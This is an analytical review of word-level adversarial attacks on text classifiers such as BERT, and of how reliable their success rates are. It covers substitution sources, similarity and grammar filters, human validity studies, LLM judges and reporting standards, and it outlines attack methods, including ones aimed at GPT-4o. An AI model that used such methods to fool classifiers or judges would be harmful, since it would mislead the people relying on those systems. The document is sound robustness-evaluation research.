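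Only 9.4% of the single-word suggestions were WordNet synonyms of the original in any sense. Another 9.8% were broader terms and 10.5% were narrower ones. A further 68.9% were in WordNet but had none of these relations to the original. Chiang and Lee's procedure would therefore put most of the suggestions in "others", even though people had supplied them as suitable replacements.

Kremer and colleagues checked people's suggestions for ten common words by hand and judged only 38 of 1,398 to be wrong. Many of the rest suited one particular sentence. For example, "charge" meant a person in someone's care in two of the sentences, but people suggested "protégé" in one and "underling" in the other. WordNet cannot list every word that works in one sentence but not in another.

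By the same standard, 4.1% of the counter-fitted candidates were synonyms in at least one sense, compared with 1.5% for mask prediction and 2.4% for reconstruction. Even among the words people suggested, only 9.4% were synonyms. The comparison with people is rough because they suggested about seven different words for each original, while the attacks had to supply 30. A shorter list of nearest neighbours might contain a larger share of synonyms.

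### A stricter test with human judges

People asked to think of replacements may suggest words they would not use themselves. Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021), in *Swords*, tested this with 1,132 of the words from Kremer and colleagues' study. They added thesaurus words to the earlier suggestions, then asked new judges whether they would consider using each word if they had written the sentence. Three judges rated each candidate, and any that got at least one yes went to seven more. They called a candidate acceptable if more than half of its judges said yes.

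By this standard, 75.7% of the earlier human suggestions were unacceptable. For example, four people had suggested "kid" for "man" in "Listen, man, he's not there!", but none of the new judges would have used it. Agreement among the people who suggest a word is therefore weak evidence that it fits.

The result differs greatly from Kremer and colleagues' hand check partly because the two checks asked different questions. A writer may reject a word that keeps the meaning because it sounds slightly wrong. Asking whether a writer would accept the word is therefore the stricter question, and a better test of whether an altered text looks natural. The looser question is closer to what an attack needs if it only aims to preserve the correct label.

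*Swords* also supports part of the objection to WordNet. Of the acceptable substitutes, 21.5% came only from people's suggestions and not from the thesaurus. That thesaurus was different from WordNet and larger, but the result shows that even a long list of synonyms leaves out good replacements. Another 42.5% of the acceptable substitutes appeared only in the thesaurus, so people missed some too.

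Lee and colleagues also tested automatic sources. They gave each source's top ten suggestions a score from 0 to 100, combining the share that were acceptable with the share of all acceptable words they included. Suggestions the judges had not rated counted as wrong. BERT scored 10.7 with the original word hidden and 15.7 with it visible, which agrees with Chiang and Lee's finding that the visible word helps. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020 that generated the substitutes as text, scored 22.7.

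GPT-3's score suggests that asking a language model directly for substitutes can give better candidates than using BERT's predictions, though the score does not measure attack success. Later models may do better, but *ProLex* (2024), a test set for substitutions that suit language learners, reports that GPT-4's candidates are not always valid.

In *Swords*, judges considered an average of 60.7 candidates for each original word and accepted 4.1. *ProLex* found an average of 2.9 acceptable substitutes, excluding words that had none. If a word has about four acceptable substitutes, a list of 30 must contain about 26 unacceptable ones, whatever its source, and a list of 50 must contain about 46.

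These numbers depend on how strict the judges are. In *Swords*, an average of 21.4 candidates per word got at least one yes, so a very lenient reader might find most of a list of 30 usable. The judges also missed some good words because they weren't on the list, such as "precinct" for "zone", which GPT-3 suggested. Even by the lenient count, more than half of a list of 50 would not get a yes from any judge. These judgments are better evidence that large substitution sets consist mostly of poor replacements than the size of the "others" class is, because they come from people reading the words in context.

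## Testing whether filters and human readers catch bad substitutions

When most words in a long substitution set are poor replacements, an attack depends on its filters to remove them. Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler's altered texts keep their meaning, their grammar and the label people would give them. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups checked such claims, some by asking readers and some by testing the filters directly.

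### What readers thought of two attacks

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler's attacks on BERT and the genetic attack on an LSTM. For each combination of attack and dataset, they showed workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, 100 texts that had fooled the model, each beside its original. Ten workers rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Asking about meaning instead of similarity matters because people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

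Readers' ratings averaged 3.28 for TextFooler's texts and 2.70 for the genetic attack's, both below the minimum average of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues require. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors after substitution than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. The paper's summary gives 38%, which is the average of TextFooler's rates on five datasets, so it probably describes TextFooler alone.

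Workers also saw a mixture of real and altered MR sentences and judged which were altered. They recognised 57% of the altered sentences and wrongly suspected 19% of the real ones. Their overall accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Stricter limits and the fall in success

Morris and colleagues then used ratings to choose new limits. Workers first rated whether replacing one word with another preserves a sentence's meaning, and the researchers used these ratings to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the two words. With that limit, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity limits from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts from each. On average, the workers agreed that the texts kept their meaning at 0.98.

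The adjusted attack uses both limits and rejects any swap that adds an error LanguageTool detects. Its search is the same as TextFooler's. The table shows success rates against BERT and the average meaning ratings.

| Dataset | TextFooler | Adjusted attack | Fall in points | Meaning rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 | 3.05 → 3.94 |
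| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 | Not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 | Not rated |

Workers also found the adjusted texts harder to spot, and their accuracy fell to 58.8%. TextFooler had changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while the adjusted attack chose "clever traits".

To measure each filter's contribution, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time.

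| Filters | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| No sentence-similarity limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No word-similarity limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

(The paper gives the MNLI rate with all filters as 14.8% in one place and 14.3% in another.)

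The word-similarity limit has by far the largest effect. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeds slightly more often than TextFooler does, even with the sentence-similarity limit still at 0.98. IMDB reviews are long, so one bad word probably changes the sentence score very little. The filters' separate effects don't add up to the total fall in success rate, because more than one filter may reject the same swap.

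### Whether word similarity can recognise a synonym

Chiang and Lee argue that a stricter word-similarity limit does not select synonyms. They took the words that TextFooler had changed in AG News stories and tested whether cosine similarity could separate synonyms that match the original word's sense in context from each of the other kinds of replacement.

Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. For a filter that accepts every word above a similarity threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are matched-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of all matched-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. Plotting precision against recall as the threshold falls gives the curve, and the area under it is 1 if every matched-sense synonym scores higher than every other word. If the order from most to least similar is synonym, inflected form, synonym, inflected form,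 precision is 1 when the filter accepts the first synonym and 2/3 when it accepts the second. One common method calculates the area as the average of these two values, which is 0.83.

| Matched-sense synonyms compared with | Area |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Inflected or derived forms | 0.433 |

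The antonym result is partly due to the test's design, because counter-fitting pushes WordNet's antonyms apart and Chiang and Lee took their test antonyms from WordNet. The test therefore provides little evidence about opposites that WordNet doesn't list.

Chiang and Lee read 0.433 as worse than chance, which would mean that inflected forms usually score higher than real synonyms. Chance is 0.5 only if the two groups are the same size, so the number alone is weak evidence. The adjusted attack's output is stronger evidence, because inflected and derived forms made up about 43% of its swaps but only 5% of TextFooler's. In one story, the adjusted attack changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed", and both swaps passed a limit of 0.9.

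### Sentence similarity and grammar checking

Chiang and Lee tested sentence similarity by replacing one to ten words in each story, using only one kind of replacement each time. After each swap, they used the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare the text around it with the same part of the original. Even with random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms in the wrong sense scored as high as those in the right sense. Inflected forms scored highest.

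An average of 0.80 would fail the filters of TextFooler and BAE, which require cosines of about 0.88 and 0.94. The heavy overlap between scores for different kinds of replacement is a more serious problem, because any single cutoff will either admit many bad swaps or reject many good ones.

The adjusted attack measured sentence similarity with a different model, a version of BERT trained on human similarity ratings. Chiang and Lee tried two smaller models trained on ratings of this kind. These were better at separating antonyms from synonyms, but still poor at separating synonyms that fit the word's sense in the sentence from synonyms for its other senses.

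How an attack applies the limit can matter more than the limit's value. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that the TextFooler program compares each altered text with the previous version, as its written algorithm implies. They changed it to compare each altered text with the original and kept the same limit.

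| TextFooler's sentence filter | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |

The filter as released therefore removed almost nothing. Much of TextFooler's success on these datasets depended on small changes that, added together, would have failed its own limit.

Chiang and Lee tested the grammar checker on 1,039 AG News stories in which LanguageTool had found no errors. They changed the verbs by a fixed rule:

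- A third-person singular verb in the present tense becomes the base form.
- A past-tense verb becomes the "-ing" form.
- Any other verb becomes the third-person singular form.

A rule that altered verbs changed "won" to "winning" in one story, which then read "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal". The rule altered an average of 4.37 verbs per story, but the grammar checker LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per story. It missed all the errors in the Phelps story.

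This helps explain why removing the grammar check raised the adjusted attack's success by less than two points. It also weakens the claim that the adjusted attack adds no grammar errors, because Morris and colleagues used LanguageTool both to filter the texts and to count their errors. An attack that searches for any text that passes its filters tends to find bad substitutions the filters miss, such as "Recall Voted".

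### Readers' ratings of single swaps

Hauser and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge word swaps from four attacks on BERT. For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five workers rated each of 100 swaps shown in an 11-word stretch of text. Workers rated how much they agreed that the meaning stayed the same on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". In a trial run, many workers agreed that "good" and "bad" were interchangeable, so the final instructions explained that two words don't have the same meaning just because they fit the same sentence.

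| Attack | Average without context | Average in context | Swaps above 5 in context | Estimated share of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly less than TextFooler |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | Below 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

PWWS's score drops by more than a point when readers see the context, as one would expect if many WordNet candidates are synonyms in the wrong sense. Unlike Chiang and Lee's count, this result does not depend on a program to predict the sense.

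The last column is an estimate, since the workers never rated whole texts. Hauser and colleagues count a text as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If p(i) is the share of successful texts with i swaps and q is the share of valid swaps, the estimate is

Σ p(i) × qⁱ.

TextFooler's q is 0.24, so a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps has about a 6% chance, and a text with five has less than a 0.1% chance. The estimate is so low because most of TextFooler's texts have more than two swaps.

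The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. If good swaps cluster in certain texts, the true share of valid attacks could be much higher. In the extreme case, 24% of texts would contain only good swaps and the rest only bad ones, so 24% would be valid however many words the attack changed. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too high, partly because readers may reject several changes together that they would accept one at a time. The headline claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning is therefore much less certain than the ratings behind it.

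Hauser and colleagues also found that the chance of readers accepting a swap rose strongly with both word and sentence similarity. This is compatible with Chiang and Lee's result, although the two seem to conflict. Hauser and colleagues pooled swaps from four attacks, including many nearly unrelated words, which similarity scores identify well. Chiang and Lee's hardest comparisons were between synonyms and close relatives of the original word.

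### Readers' labels for whole texts

Even when an altered text fails the meaning test, its original label can still be correct. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest of these studies, with 378 participants and more than 3,000 original and altered texts. The altered texts came from nine attacks on DistilBERT classifiers of IMDB, MR and Yelp reviews. Participants saw one text at a time, labelled it as positive or negative, and judged whether a computer had altered it.

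| Attack | Candidate source | Given the original label |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered texts) | | 88.8% |
| Improved genetic attack | Counter-fitted vectors | 87.5% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% |
| Faster genetic attack | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1% |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% |
| BAE | BERT | 55.4% |
| CLARE | Small RoBERTa | 55.4% |

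The ninth attack, which Kuleshov and colleagues published in 2018, scored 86.8%. Its score and those of the three vector attacks did not differ significantly from the score for the unaltered texts. For BAE and CLARE, readers agreed with the original label only slightly more often than chance.

The vector attacks may rank better at preserving sentiment because of their filters as well as their synonym source. All three require a replacement to be sufficiently similar to the original word, and none of the other five attacks in the table does. This requirement screens out antonyms, the replacements most likely to reverse a review's sentiment.

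Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants gave 28% of altered texts a different label from the original. They also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for about 17 of those 28 points. Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered and picked out about half of the changed words.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that TextFooler did comparatively well in a smaller human evaluation. On one set of Yelp reviews, TextFooler was the only method tested that did not produce poor paraphrases, and in one setting readers found its texts slightly more fluent than the originals.

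### People as attackers

If automatic attacks produce bad texts, good ones may be hard to find by any method. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by asking 43 people to attack a RoBERTa classifier. After some practice tasks, each person worked on four IMDB reviews and could only replace single words. The screen showed which words mattered most to the classifier and how each change affected its output.

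Participants changed the classifier's answer in 86% of cases when they could use any replacements, and in 49% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. The researchers then ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews, and other readers rated the sentiment of all the resulting texts.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Texts with more grammar errors than the original | Average queries per success |
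|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 34.7% | 11 |
| Faster genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 56.5% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 92.4% | 293 |
| Particle swarm, HowNet | 100.0% | 82% | 22.4% | 140,956 |

(The query averages cover only successful texts that kept their sentiment.)

People kept the sentiment less often than any of the programs, despite instructions to preserve it. Their failed attempts kept it 90% of the time, so the changes that fooled the classifier often also changed how readers judged the sentiment. About 28% of the reviews (58% of 48.8%) ended with a version that fooled the classifier and kept its sentiment. Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between the successful human texts and the automatic ones.

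One of their examples shows how TextFooler can keep 93% of its labels here even though Hauser and colleagues estimate that only 4% of its texts preserve meaning. A review called a film "one of the dullest movies" its author had seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", the HowNet attack used "deepest", and a human attacker used "simplest" and made one other change. None of these is a synonym, and "neatest" reverses the remark. Readers still rated all three versions strongly negative because the rest of the review was hostile. The classifier wrongly called them positive, which reveals a weakness but doesn't show that synonyms can fool it.

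### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), Chiang and Lee compared ratings of altered AG News stories from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, with ratings from three teachers. Higher ratings meant that a story kept more of its original meaning.

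| Attack | Teachers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.88 | 2.37 |
| PWWS | 1.85 | 3.21 |
| BAE | 3.02 | 3.69 |

The model rated every attack higher than the teachers did, and the gap was largest for PWWS. The teachers found PWWS and TextFooler equally bad, but anyone relying on the model would conclude that PWWS preserves meaning much better. An error like this would distort a comparison between sources of candidate words.

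The teachers also preferred BAE, although Hauser and colleagues' workers gave its individual swaps the lowest ratings. BAE changes few words, so a whole story can keep most of its meaning even if each swap is poor. The ranking of attacks therefore depends on whether people judge individual swaps or whole texts.

Newer judges may do better, though the recent tests used other attacks. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to decide whether altered inputs still meant the same as the originals. On 150 examples, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.68 and 0.64, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.63, so the model agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

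*YESciEval* (2025), however, reports that a small Llama model gave overly high scores to scientific answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges of harmful answers against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that their accuracy could fall almost to chance when the attacks, models or topics changed. When a judge is used inside an attack, the search will also favour any bad text that the judge wrongly accepts, as it did with LanguageTool. People should therefore check the texts that pass a model filter.

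### Whether strict filters reveal robustness

A low success rate under strict filters could mean that few label-changing texts exist, or that the search can no longer find them. Morris and colleagues' results favour the first explanation. When they replaced the adjusted attack's greedy search with a genetic one on MR, success rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, even though the genetic search made 4,432 queries per text instead of 27.

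But Hauser and colleagues object that the adjusted attack's filters may have removed good synonyms along with the bad ones, so a nearly empty search space doesn't show that BERT handles synonyms well. Their workers accepted some swaps with similarities well below the attack's limits, and the attack never tests those swaps. It mostly tests inflected forms.

Looser limits give very different answers. The table shows Hauser and colleagues' results for TextFooler against BERT, with every text compared with its original.

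| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

They conclude that BERT is much more robust than earlier attacks suggested. The attack success rate does fall, but nobody rated the texts that each setting admitted or rejected, so the table cannot show which row best reflects BERT's actual vulnerability to synonym substitution.

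The results of adding a word-similarity limit of 0.5 to other attacks are equally ambiguous. On AG News, it cut PWWS's success rate from 65.0% to 16.4%, BERT-Attack's from 79.4% to 20.7%, and BAE's from 14.3% to 0.3%. Many of the rejected swaps were surely bad, but the filter measures similarity with the counter-fitted vectors, so it also rejects good synonyms from WordNet or BERT that those vectors place too far from the original word. Hauser and colleagues attribute BAE's drop to how few words satisfy its language model and both similarity limits at once.

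TextAttack's documentation recommends limits based on human ratings, which is better than choosing them by success rate. But an average rating doesn't show how many good swaps a limit rejects. In a more direct test, people would first approve the substitution sets, as the judges in *Swords* did, and an attack would then search those sets with no similarity filter. A failed attack would be evidence of robustness to synonyms, and a successful one would be hard to attribute to a bad substitution if readers also accepted the finished text.

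## Reporting a success rate so that it can be compared

Few attacks choose substitutes from sets that people have approved beforehand. Most published success rates come from different search spaces, and an unknown share of the successes are invalid texts. Researchers can make the rates easier to compare by rerunning the attacks in one shared search space and multiplying each success rate by the share of successes that are valid.

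### Eight attacks in two standard search spaces

Zhan and colleagues compared the genetic attacks in two standard search spaces. The HowNet space is strict and the RoBERTa space is loose.

| Setting | Strict space | Loose space |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Texts that should escape people and detection systems | Testing robustness and producing extra training texts |
| Candidate source | HowNet | RoBERTa |
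| Candidate count (k) | 20 | 20 |
| Word-similarity limit | None | None |
| Text-similarity limit | BERTScore of at least 0.95 | None |
| Part-of-speech filter | None | None |
| Stop words | Attacks cannot replace words on NLTK's list | No rule |

They ran eight attacks against BERT, each with its usual settings, then ran each search method again in both spaces. The table omits the three genetic attacks and gives the other five attacks' success rates on AG News, with each one's rank among all eight.

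| Attack | Usual settings | Strict space | Loose space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 56.84% (1st) | 25.61% (1st) | 94.04% (1st) |
| TextBugger | 54.38% (2nd) | 10.84% (6th) | 87.26% (2nd) |
| TextFooler | 50.63% (3rd) | 8.33% (8th) | 85.15% (3rd) |
| PWWS | 46.46% (4th) | 20.77% (4th) | 82.11% (4th) |
| BAE | 17.87% (7th) | 9.66% (7th) | 81.62% (5th) |

TextFooler beats PWWS by about four points with the usual settings and by three in the loose space, but loses by more than 12 in the strict space. BAE trails the original genetic attack by eight points with the usual settings but leads it by 44 in the loose space.

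Comparing TextFooler with BAE shows most clearly how much the search space can matter. With their usual settings, TextFooler leads by 32.8 points on AG News and 10.5 on MR. When both attacks use the same search space, they are never more than 3.5 points apart, and BAE is slightly ahead in three of the four comparisons. Nearly all of TextFooler's usual lead therefore comes from its candidates and filters rather than its search.

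PWWS may do better in the strict space because of how it ranks words. The text-similarity limit allows only a few changes, so the attack must choose the right words to change. TextFooler ranks words by the effect of deleting them, but an important word may have no useful substitute in HowNet. PWWS tries substitutes before ranking the words and includes their effect in the ranking. TextFooler, BAE and TextBugger all rank words before trying any substitutes, and they have the three lowest success rates in the strict space on both datasets. Zhan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

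Particle swarm comes first in all three columns, but it needs far more queries. In the loose space, it made 14,804 queries per success, compared with 314 for TextFooler. With a limit of a few hundred queries per text, TextFooler would probably come first.

Running attacks in the same space makes comparing search methods fairer, but it does not make the altered texts valid, and nobody rated the texts from either space. The strict space did improve the automatic measures. For example, TextFooler raised perplexity by 52% there, compared with 445% under its usual settings.

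### Correcting a success rate for validity

If readers have labelled a sample of the successful texts, the correction is one multiplication:

valid success rate = attack success rate × validity rate.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 662 of 1,000 texts, and readers assign the original label to 74.5% of the successful texts. About 493 of the successes are then valid, so the valid success rate is 49.3%.

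These are the rates for one attack in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, which measured validity on SST-2. Three workers labelled each text as positive or negative, and the majority decided. For the rows with looser limits, Zang and colleagues allowed up to 10 vector candidates per word instead of four. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Victim model | Candidates and search | Success rate | Validity rate | Valid success rate |
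|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Vectors, genetic | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49.3% |
| BERT | Vectors with looser limits, genetic | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47.2% |
| BERT | WordNet, greedy | 64.6% | 66.5% | 43.0% |
| BERT | HowNet, particle swarm | 91.2% | 72.0% | 65.7% |
| BiLSTM | Vectors, genetic | 67.7% | 65.5% | 44.3% |
| BiLSTM | Vectors with looser limits, genetic | 90.3% | 59.5% | 53.7% |
| BiLSTM | WordNet, greedy | 73.3% | 72.0% | 52.8% |
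| BiLSTM | HowNet, particle swarm | 93.8% | 70.5% | 66.1% |

Against BERT, looser limits raised the success rate by 17.3 points, but the valid success rate fell from about 49% to 47%. The attack found many more texts that changed BERT's answer, but no more that readers would accept. Against the BiLSTM, the valid success rate rose from about 44% to 54%, so some of the extra successes were valid. Whether looser limits produce more valid successes can therefore depend on the classifier.

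The HowNet attack still leads after the correction. However, it also used a different search method, and validity here means only that the sentiment label stayed the same.

These products are less precise than they look because the readers labelled samples of 200 texts, which gives a validity rate near 60% a margin of error of about seven points. The two-point fall against BERT could easily be due to chance, but the nine-point rise against the BiLSTM is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce.

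Readers also matched the dataset's label on only 90% of the original sentences, so an attack that never changed the label readers chose would still have a validity rate of about 90%. Dividing each validity rate by 0.9 roughly corrects for this, and raises 74.5% to 82.8%. It raises every product in the same proportion, so the order of the attacks stays the same. It would be better to show readers the originals first and attack only the sentences on which they agree with the dataset.

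The product also depends on where the search stops. An attack normally stops at the first text that changes the label. If that text is invalid, the input does not count as a valid success, even if the search space also contains a valid text that changes the label. Looser limits add invalid candidates that the search may reach first, so the valid success rate can fall even when the larger space still contains every valid text from the smaller one.

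The validity of altered texts also matters for defence. Zang and colleagues retrained the BiLSTM after adding 692 altered texts from their HowNet attack to its training data, which lowered the attack's success rate by 2.9 points. The rate fell by 4.3 points when they instead used 692 texts that they had checked by hand for validity.

### What to report

Zhan and colleagues identify three common faults in earlier papers: too little detail about the search space, comparisons between attacks that use different spaces, and missing measures of cost or text quality. To avoid them, researchers should state the following with every success rate:

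- The candidate source and its version, such as the exact file of word vectors or the exact language model.
- The candidate count k, and the average number of candidates left after filtering.
- The similarity limits for words and for texts, with the scale, the model that computes the score, and the version of the text used for comparison.
- The part-of-speech rule, including whether nouns and verbs can replace each other.
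- The stop-word list, and whether it protects words in the original, bans them as replacements, or both.
- The cap on changes, and whether it is a number or a share of words.
- The denominator, and how many altered texts the attack may try for each input.
- The query budget, and whether it includes queries made before the attack starts.
- The validity rate, with the number of texts and readers, and the readers' agreement with the labels of the unaltered texts.

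Units can cause confusion even when a paper gives the number. Zhan and colleagues report that TextFooler changed an average of 19.61 words per text on MR, but MR sentences average only about 20 words, so the figure is probably a percentage.

Changing the query budget alone can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran TextFooler and TextBugger against BERT on MR with three budgets.

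| Queries allowed | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.69% | 32.57% |
| 100 | 51.87% | 58.92% |
| 150 | 73.24% | 63.28% |

TextBugger wins with 50 or 100 queries and TextFooler wins with 150. Jin and colleagues' original figure for TextFooler was 86.6%.

A small query budget lowers TextFooler's success rate especially sharply when texts are long. *SEP-Attack* allows it 100 queries per text and reports a success rate of 7.1% against BERT on IMDB. TextFooler uses about one query per word to rank the words, and Guo and colleagues give the average IMDB review as 215 words, so most attacks would run out of queries before they replaced anything. With 1,000 queries, Guo and colleagues measured a success rate of 75.0%.

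### How three recent papers describe their attacks

The *LBA* attack has access only to the victim model's predicted label, not its confidence. It makes random substitutions until the label changes, then tries further swaps to make the text more fluent and closer to the original. *SEP-Attack* prepares its texts on stand-in models. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a stand-in model, but attacks classifiers that can give several labels or generate new ones.

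The table compares the three papers with the list. The last column follows the authors' description of their method and experimental set-up.

| Item | Guo and colleagues | *SEP-Attack* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate source | Not named | Not named | An unnamed "synonym generation tool" |
| Candidate count | Not given | Not given | r, with no value |
| Word-similarity limit | Not given | Not given | Not given |
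| Text-similarity limit | None; similarity is part of a score | Not given | 0.94, as a stopping rule |
| Part-of-speech rule | Replacement must match | Replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Not given |
| Stop-word list | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Cap on changes | Not given | Distance of 0.15 | Not given |
| Denominator | Implied: correctly classified texts | Correctly classified texts | All attacked texts, for several labels |
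| Query budget | 50 to 1,000, depending on dataset | 10, against 100 for some rivals | 1 or 5, plus 50 for preparation |
| Human validity | Two datasets, 50 texts each | None | None among the listed measures |

None of the three names its candidate source, so nobody could rebuild the substitution sets from the descriptions alone. Guo and colleagues take their starting method from *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, and may have taken its synonym sets too. In one of their examples, a rival attack that uses the same starting method changed "always" to the Spanish "siempre" in a restaurant review. WordNet's English synsets would not normally supply a Spanish word, but counter-fitted vectors might, since the French "jeu" was among their neighbours for "Sets". Counter-fitted vectors are therefore a reasonable guess, but readers shouldn't have to guess the source.

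*SEP-Attack* uses part of speech to restrict which words the attack may replace, but does not require the replacement to have the same part of speech. Its examples include "employers" changed to "employing" and "supporting" changed to "aid". In the business story that contained "employers", the attack also changed "organisation" to "organisms", and BERT then classified the story as science and technology, a label that "organisms" reasonably supports.

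The cap is also unclear, because *SEP-Attack* describes the distance only as a measure of how much the text has changed. If 0.15 is a share of words, the attack can change up to three words in a 20-word sentence. If it is a distance between sentence vectors, the number of words the attack can change could be quite different.

It also gives two success rates against BERT on Yelp, 93.0% in the main table and 99.1% in the ablation table. The main table gives the same 99.1% for IMDB. Without its final selection step, the attack scored 92.7% on Yelp, so the step adds 6.4 points if 99.1% is right but only 0.3 if 93.0% is right. A separate test of the selection setting also gives 93.0%, so the smaller gain is more likely.

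When a classifier gives several labels, Wang and colleagues measure success as the share of a text's original labels that disappear, averaged over all texts. If a sentence first gets "joy", "surprise" and "love" and its altered version gets only "joy", the attack scores two thirds. An average of 50% could mean that half the texts lost every label or that every text lost half its labels, so it cannot be compared with an ordinary success rate.

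Under one rule for large language models, an attack succeeds when the model's new answer differs from its old one. As written, this rule would count a change from "joy" to "happy" as a success, although both answers describe the same emotion. Researchers who attack models that can produce labels outside a fixed set should also say which answers they treat as equivalent.

The similarity limit of 0.94 does not filter out less similar texts either. The attack replaces words one at a time until the stand-in model's label changes or similarity falls to 0.94 or lower. According to the formula, it then keeps the last text, even if its similarity is below 0.94.

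The number of tries greatly affects these results. With one altered text for each input, Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 45.5% against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a dataset of emotional messages. With five, the rate is 69.4%, well below the roughly 95% expected from five independent tries. The attack also makes queries to the victim model on 50 texts to train its stand-in, but the "one query" excludes them. Guo and colleagues do count the queries their attack uses to find its starting text.

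Of the three, only Guo and colleagues report human labels, and their results show why these are necessary. In their main comparison, the five attacks that use only the model's predicted labels all start in the same way, so they have the same success rate, 93.6% against BERT on MR with 100 queries. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts from each attack. They gave the original label to 70.4% of the *LBA* texts and to between 62.8% and 67.5% of the others.

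The valid success rate of the *LBA* attack is therefore about 66%. With only 50 texts, its 2.9-point lead over the next attack could easily be due to chance. Guo and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves the original meaning, but volunteers chose a different label almost 30% of the time on MR, compared with about 9% on IMDB. Guo and colleagues do not report the volunteers' accuracy on unaltered texts, which would show how much of this disagreement came from the attack.

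*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) defines success more completely. To count as a success, an altered text must change the model's answer on an input it originally classified correctly, change no more than a stated share of the words, reach a minimum similarity to the original, and be found within the query budget. Every altered version is compared with the original text, so small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

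One method runs three attacks in sequence and counts a success if any of them works. One of the attacks it can use takes candidates from a masked language model, while others use synonym sets. The combined attack can therefore draw on several search spaces, so researchers who report a rate for such a sequence should give the source, candidate count and filters of each attack in it.
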